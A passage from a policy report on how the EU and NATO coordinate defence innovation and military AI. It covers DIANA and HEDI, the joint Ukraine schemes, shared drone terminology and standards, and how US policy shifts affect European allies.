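DIANA and HEDI appear to have no similar agreement. The agency's booklet describes "close coordination" with DIANA to avoid fragmentation but mentions no agreement. Neither do the entries on emerging technology in the two latest EU–NATO progress reports, although the earlier report does include the memorandum between the funds. DIANA and HEDI may have signed an agreement without publicizing it, but the public evidence points to contact between staffs.

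According to NATO, its staff and the European Defence Agency's took part in meetings of the agency's innovation network and of NATO's Innovation Ranges initiative in the year to May 2026. These meetings can help officials avoid launching the same competition twice, but they do not give a company in one organisation's scheme access to the other's money or test sites.

The two organisations have built parallel schemes with the same partner, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster. The EU announced BraveTech EU in July 2025. In its first phase, a group of private accelerators selects promising products at events across Europe. The agency then tests them in conditions based on the war, with €35 million from the European Commission (2026). This is much more than the agency spent on its 2025 field trials, and the testing gives it a direct role in choosing technology for urgent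 use.

NATO followed in November 2025 with UNITE – Brave NATO. Teams of allied and Ukrainian companies compete for contracts in counter-drone technology, air defence and secure communications. NATO and Ukraine are each providing half of the €10 million for the first competition and could raise the total to €50 million, according to NCIA (2026), the NATO communications agency that runs it. Companies from all three countries in the example could look for a Ukrainian partner, but NCIA tells them to check their eligibility with their national delegation first.

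The schemes have similar aims but separate funding and procedures. EU and NATO staffs discuss them together, and Brave1 is well placed to notice when both schemes are about to fund the same thing.

### Is the duplication a problem?

Antonio Calcara of the Brussels School of Governance considers some duplication useful. In *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward* (2023), he points out that private venture investors back many start-ups because they expect most to fail. He suggests the EU and NATO could likewise support competing groups of companies, and sometimes invest in the same one. He also proposes opening DIANA's accelerator sites to EU-funded projects, so that soldiers and developers from both organisations could work together.

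Calcara wrote before DIANA had chosen its first companies, so he could not judge its results. His case for competition is strongest at the early stage, when grants are small and nobody knows which idea will work. Sharing the sites would be complicated because EU-funded projects can include companies from Austria or Ireland, which DIANA's call excludes. NATO governments would have to decide what those companies could see and use.

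In July 2026, the Commission proposed five flagship projects under EDIP, and four days later NATO endorsed a new industrial strategy. NATO can tell manufacturers what the alliance needs but cannot commit any ally to buying it, while the EU can fund only products that meet its content rules. Miro Sedlák, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA that year, fears that a medium-sized supplier that needs to expand will respond to these signals by building a smaller factory or waiting.

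Sedlák gives no example of a company that has done so, and his argument is more about production than research. His argument still matters to an AI start-up that leaves DIANA with a working product, because choosing an American cloud provider or a Turkish drone as a component could later affect its access to EU grants. He proposes three measures, none of which would require a treaty: a shared statement of demand, mutual recognition of routine paperwork, and a single entry point for smaller companies that qualify under both systems.

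The EU argues for a European preference on grounds of control as well as jobs. Public money spent inside the bloc helps build factories and skills that European armies can use in a crisis. If a European company controls the design, an army can have the product changed without a foreign government's permission. The agency's white paper raised the same concern about foreign suppliers of AI.

Because of the preference, the armies it is meant to protect may also have to pass over a better British or Turkish product, or pay for it without EU help, even though they would fight alongside British and Turkish forces in NATO. Sedlák's reforms would make the rules easier to follow, but armies would still face that choice.

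## Joint work on AI and autonomy, 2024 to 2026

DIANA and HEDI have separate budgets and rules, but EU and NATO officials have discussed both since March 2024 in a Structured Dialogue on emerging technologies. The dialogue also covers AI, though the staffs have reported no common standard for it. They have made more progress on drones and other autonomous machines. By May 2026 they had produced a shared vocabulary for such machines, NATO had changed one of its drone standards to fit the agency's rules, and the two organisations were running a large naval trial with Portugal.

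### Three years of talks

At the first Structured Dialogue on emerging and disruptive technologies, in March 2024, EU and NATO staff reviewed how each side was carrying out its programmes, according to NATO's *Ninth progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals*. These included DIANA, the NATO Innovation Fund, HEDI and the Commission's scheme for start-ups. AI came up more in contacts between researchers. The agency discussed AI, space and technology forecasting with NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), which runs research for the alliance. Drone experts from both sides also looked for areas where their research on autonomy and AI could fit together.

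The second Structured Dialogue, in December 2024, had a wider agenda. According to the European External Action Service, it included military and dual-use applications of AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, as well as NATO's plan for adopting new technology faster. Officials also discussed how to finance, test and validate new technology. The agency's white paper has most to offer NATO on testing. In the same year, EU staff and the STO discussed the responsible use of AI, and staff who support the agency's research groups exchanged views on AI with their counterparts in NATO's working groups.

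In the year to May 2026, the staffs added separate talks on AI. NATO's eleventh progress report gives no date, agenda or list of participants for them. Under the Structured Dialogue, officials focused on AI, quantum technology and the two schemes with Ukraine, BraveTech EU and UNITE – Brave NATO. The agency and the STO discussed "the ethical development and deployment of AI" and reaffirmed that they would support each other's research groups.

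AI has therefore grown from one item on a list of research topics into a subject with its own meetings, but it is hard to tell what the officials agreed. The tenth and eleventh reports, which the staffs wrote themselves, name neither NATO's six principles nor the TAID white paper. (The "White Paper" in the tenth report is the EU's 2025 plan for rearmament.) The agency published the TAID paper in May 2025, the last month the tenth report covers, so its absence there means little. Its absence from the eleventh is more significant, because officials had a full year to discuss it. They may have compared the two frameworks in private, but neither report contains evidence that they did.

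The staffs also count their cross-briefings. The total rose from about 260 to 325 in the year to May 2025, but only to about 340 in the next. It covers every subject from energy to the Western Balkans, and the staffs do not say how many briefings concerned AI. It also counts a detailed session on testing software the same as a routine update, and does not show whether anyone changed a plan afterwards. The slower rise does not prove that officials did less on AI, since the new staff talks are a different kind of meeting.

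### A common vocabulary for autonomous machines

Both organisations wanted clearer terms for autonomous systems. *The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls for a single taxonomy covering machines on land, in the air and at sea. NATO wants its members to reach "a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems". If each organisation had written its own definitions, the 23 countries that belong to both would have had two sets for the same equipment.

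In September 2025 João Caetano of the agency gave a talk in Brussels on harmonising the two organisations' terms, according to IEEE's *International Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Symposium Agenda* (2025). Two engineers from the American company Collins Aerospace spoke just before him on NATO's autonomy guidelines. By May 2026 the staffs could report that the work had resulted in a NATO standardisation recommendation, STANREC 4887, "across 36 Nations".

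The staffs worked on a lexicon, a taxonomy and an ontology. A lexicon defines terms, and a taxonomy sorts things into classes. An ontology describes how those classes are related, for example that a vehicle carries sensors and needs some of them to navigate.

The European Defence Agency favours a taxonomy that treats "autonomy as a function", describing how independently a machine performs each task. A drone might fly and land by itself, search for vehicles under supervision, and require a person to decide whether to attack. Calling the whole drone "semi-autonomous" would hide these differences.

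Suppose a Norwegian drone and a Spanish ground robot are to carry supplies together. The Norwegian manual calls the drone's route-finding "supervised", meaning that the drone proposes a route and waits for approval. The Spanish army uses the same word for a robot that sets off unless its operator stops it. A commander who read only the manuals might wrongly expect a person to approve both routes. If both armies used the same definitions, planners would see the difference before the mission, and engineers could write software that passed a task from one machine to the other only when the right operator had control.

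Even with a shared vocabulary, the drone and the robot would still need compatible radios and data formats. The two armies could also agree on what "supervised" means but disagree about whether supervision is enough.

Countries may also ignore STANREC 4887, because it is a recommendation. Exactly 36 countries belong to the EU, NATO or both, so the figure of 36 probably describes whom the recommendation is for, and it does not show that 36 armies use it. Even so, the group includes both Cyprus and Türkiye, whose dispute still blocks an agreement on sharing secrets. A voluntary list of technical terms requires much less of either government than that agreement would.

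### Drone categories and trials at sea

The change to NATO's drone standard has more formal weight because the standard, STANAG 4670, is an agreement that nations ratify. It covers the training of drone crews. According to NATO, the alliance adapted and ratified the standard to complement the agency's framework for drone operations, and it now has open, specific and certificated categories of operation.

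The EU's civil drone rules use almost the same category names. Open flights carry little risk and need no permission in advance. For specific flights, the operator normally has to assess the risks and obtain an authorisation. Certified flights are risky enough to need controls like those for crewed aircraft. If armed forces apply the military categories in a similar way, it should be easier for countries to accept each other's crews and for military drones to cross borders in airspace shared with civil aircraft.

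Neither document is specifically about AI, since a remote-controlled drone needs a category just as much as one that navigates itself. The changes matter for AI because armies will use much of it in such machines, and because the changes show that the staffs can turn meetings into published standards. The staffs do not report which countries have put either document into practice.

The two organisations also test machines together at REPMUS, an exercise the Portuguese Navy hosts for uncrewed vessels and other maritime robots. NATO calls it the world's largest event of its kind. NATO and the agency co-organised the 14th edition in September 2024 and the 15th in 2025. In 2024, NATO experts also joined workshops on uncrewed maritime systems that the agency held in connection with the exercise.

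At REPMUS, crews and engineers can test whether machines from different countries work together at sea, but the progress reports give no results from either edition, such as which systems exchanged data successfully or how any AI performed. Outsiders can therefore see that the organisations cooperate on trials but cannot judge how much more compatible the machines have become.

### NATO writes standards and the agency supports research

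In practice, NATO leads on military standards, and the EU accepts this. Spatafora notes that Mark Rutte released a set of NATO standards to the EU soon after becoming Secretary General in 2024, in response to EU requests for more information. The agency lists NATO standardization agreements (STANAGs) as best practice in its reference system for defence standards, and the European Defence Fund cites unclassified ones in its calls for proposals where they apply. A company that builds an AI-guided drone with EU money can therefore design it to NATO standards from the start.

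At regular meetings on drones, NATO's experts also present armed forces' operational requirements, and the agency's experts describe EU investment, research and development projects. But EU staff cannot see the classified parts of NATO's defence planning. The agency may know, for example, that NATO wants drones that can operate without satellite navigation, but not how many it wants or which war plan they are for.

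The agency contributes by helping countries do research together. Its January 2024 action plan on autonomous systems runs in three phases until 2038. It covers better individual machines, machines that cooperate, and mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles across land, air and sea. The plan's flagship projects are swarms for surveillance, swarms for carrying supplies, and teams of people and machines that coordinate their fire. The agency wants to bring all three to level 6 on the technology readiness scale, roughly the stage at which a prototype works in realistic conditions.

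The agency's plan excludes lethal autonomous weapons from its work on mixed teams, but NATO's principles do not rule out any class of weapon. If NATO's planners asked for a lethal autonomous weapon, countries that wanted to develop one together would have to do so outside that part of the plan.

The division between standards and research is not strict. NATO adapted STANAG 4670 to the agency's framework. NATO also does research with EU support. The STO's maritime research centre has worked on PROMENADE, a Commission-backed project to detect and track ships automatically and analyse their behaviour. The arrangement works because NATO has the military commands that will use the equipment and the EU has money to develop it.

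### A stronger agency and a different American policy

EU governments have been strengthening the European Defence Agency since its October 2025 mandate. After the May 2026 plan for more research and joint procurement, they decided in September to strengthen it further, and in November ministers made decisions on joint projects and the budget.

Joint procurement could change the agency's position more than extra research, which would expand what it already does. Countries that buy a drone together can write STANREC 4887, or tests from the TAID white paper, into the contract. The supplier would then have to comply with texts that are voluntary for governments. The agency would gain influence over how European armies use AI only when governments chose to buy through it, and it would not take over NATO's role in standards.

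ICDS (2026), a think tank in Tallinn, argues in a November brief that competition with China has led the second Trump administration to set aside many of the concerns behind the AI strategy that NATO's governments agreed on in 2021. It cites National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI models and for protecting them from Chinese influence. The Pentagon's new AI strategy has similar aims. In the think tank's view, Washington increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory limits, while Europeans care more about safety, transparency and accountability.

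The contrast over speed is less sharp than this suggests, because European allies also agreed to NATO's 2024 revision, which emphasises rapid adoption. The difference over limits is more serious because, according to ICDS, European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with NATO's principles. Buyers still appear to have no NATO certification standard for checking this, so a European ministry that can no longer rely on American policy would have to demand evidence from the supplier. The white paper describes how to produce that evidence, so the change in American policy makes the agency's work more useful to European allies.

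### Would the EU and NATO drift apart?

*AI and Allied Defence*, by the Bratislava think tank GLOBSEC, warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO, which gives priority to forces that can work together, and the EU, which gives priority to control over its own technology and industry. GLOBSEC accepts separate approaches in principle, but fears that the two sides will build incompatible AI systems, data arrangements and tests, and that allies will discover this in a crisis. It expects decisions in the next two to three years to determine whether this happens.

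EDA and NATO staff found differences in their terms and categories for drones and reduced them, which is evidence against the idea that the two organisations are already diverging. On AI, however, officials have discussed ethics for years without reporting a common test or standard, and the two frameworks still differ on dependence on foreign suppliers. The gap is wider in industrial policy, and staff meetings cannot close it because governments chose it. CEPA's *NATO and the EU* points out that NATO's industrial strategy is meant to keep American, British and Turkish suppliers involved, which conflicts with the EU's content rules.

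GLOBSEC proposes "responsibility by design" as a common baseline that would leave each organisation its own mandate. STANREC 4887 offers a possible route, because officials could prepare a voluntary text on testing AI without a joint decision by all 36 governments. Such a text would be harder to write than a vocabulary, because a common test might require a country to reject a system it had already bought, whereas agreeing on what "supervised" means requires no change to equipment.

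Erik Stijnman, a Dutch army officer at the Clingendael Institute in The Hague, argues in *ReArm Europe* (2025) that much of the equipment Europe is now ordering will arrive after 2030, which may be too late to deter Russia. He wants armies to use AI first to connect the weapons they already have, such as air defences, artillery and drones. His example is Ukraine, where small AI models and a cloud-based network called DELTA helped cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from 12–48 hours before 2022 to 3–15 minutes by 2025. He thinks bodies such as the European Defence Agency should coordinate this, because individual companies cannot make all these weapons work together.

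The agency has some relevant experience, including the shared vocabulary and HEDI's field trials. But connecting air defences and artillery for a war with Russia depends on NATO's standards and on its plans, some of which the agency cannot see. By 2024, NATO had also brought DELTA to one of its own interoperability exercises. Stijnman does not explain how the agency would divide the work with NATO. The agency could more easily organise research, trials and purchases for a group of willing countries, using requirements that NATO supplied. The agency's timetable is also a problem, because the first phase of its plan for autonomous systems lasts until 2029.

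NATO's leadership wants to keep the United States at the centre of European defence. In January 2026 Rutte told members of the European Parliament that anyone who thought Europe could defend itself without the US should "keep on dreaming", as Spatafora reports. Several European leaders objected. On AI, Rutte has a strong case for now, because NATO's operational command already uses Palantir's software and European armies depend heavily on American cloud services, computing power and models. Even ICDS, which wants Europeans to be able to use military AI without the United States, says they would have to build an entire AI ecosystem to do so.

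That dependence would make a break more damaging, but it does not make one less likely. Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, report that the Trump administration suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warning of ballistic missiles, in October 2026. An army that plans its air defence with American software and data has reason to ask what would still work if it lost access to them. Spatafora's account also shows that Washington is asking Europeans to take the lead in their own defence even as it criticises EU plans to favour European suppliers.

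Fix and Fiott describe three possible arrangements for a Europe with less American protection, and expect some combination of them. In a more European NATO, the alliance could keep writing standards and requirements while the agency supported research. A European defence union would have to produce its own military requirements, which the agency now gets from NATO. A coalition of willing countries, including Ukraine, could act more flexibly but would lack central planning. Its members could still use STANREC 4887, because the meaning of "supervised" does not depend on who is in command.
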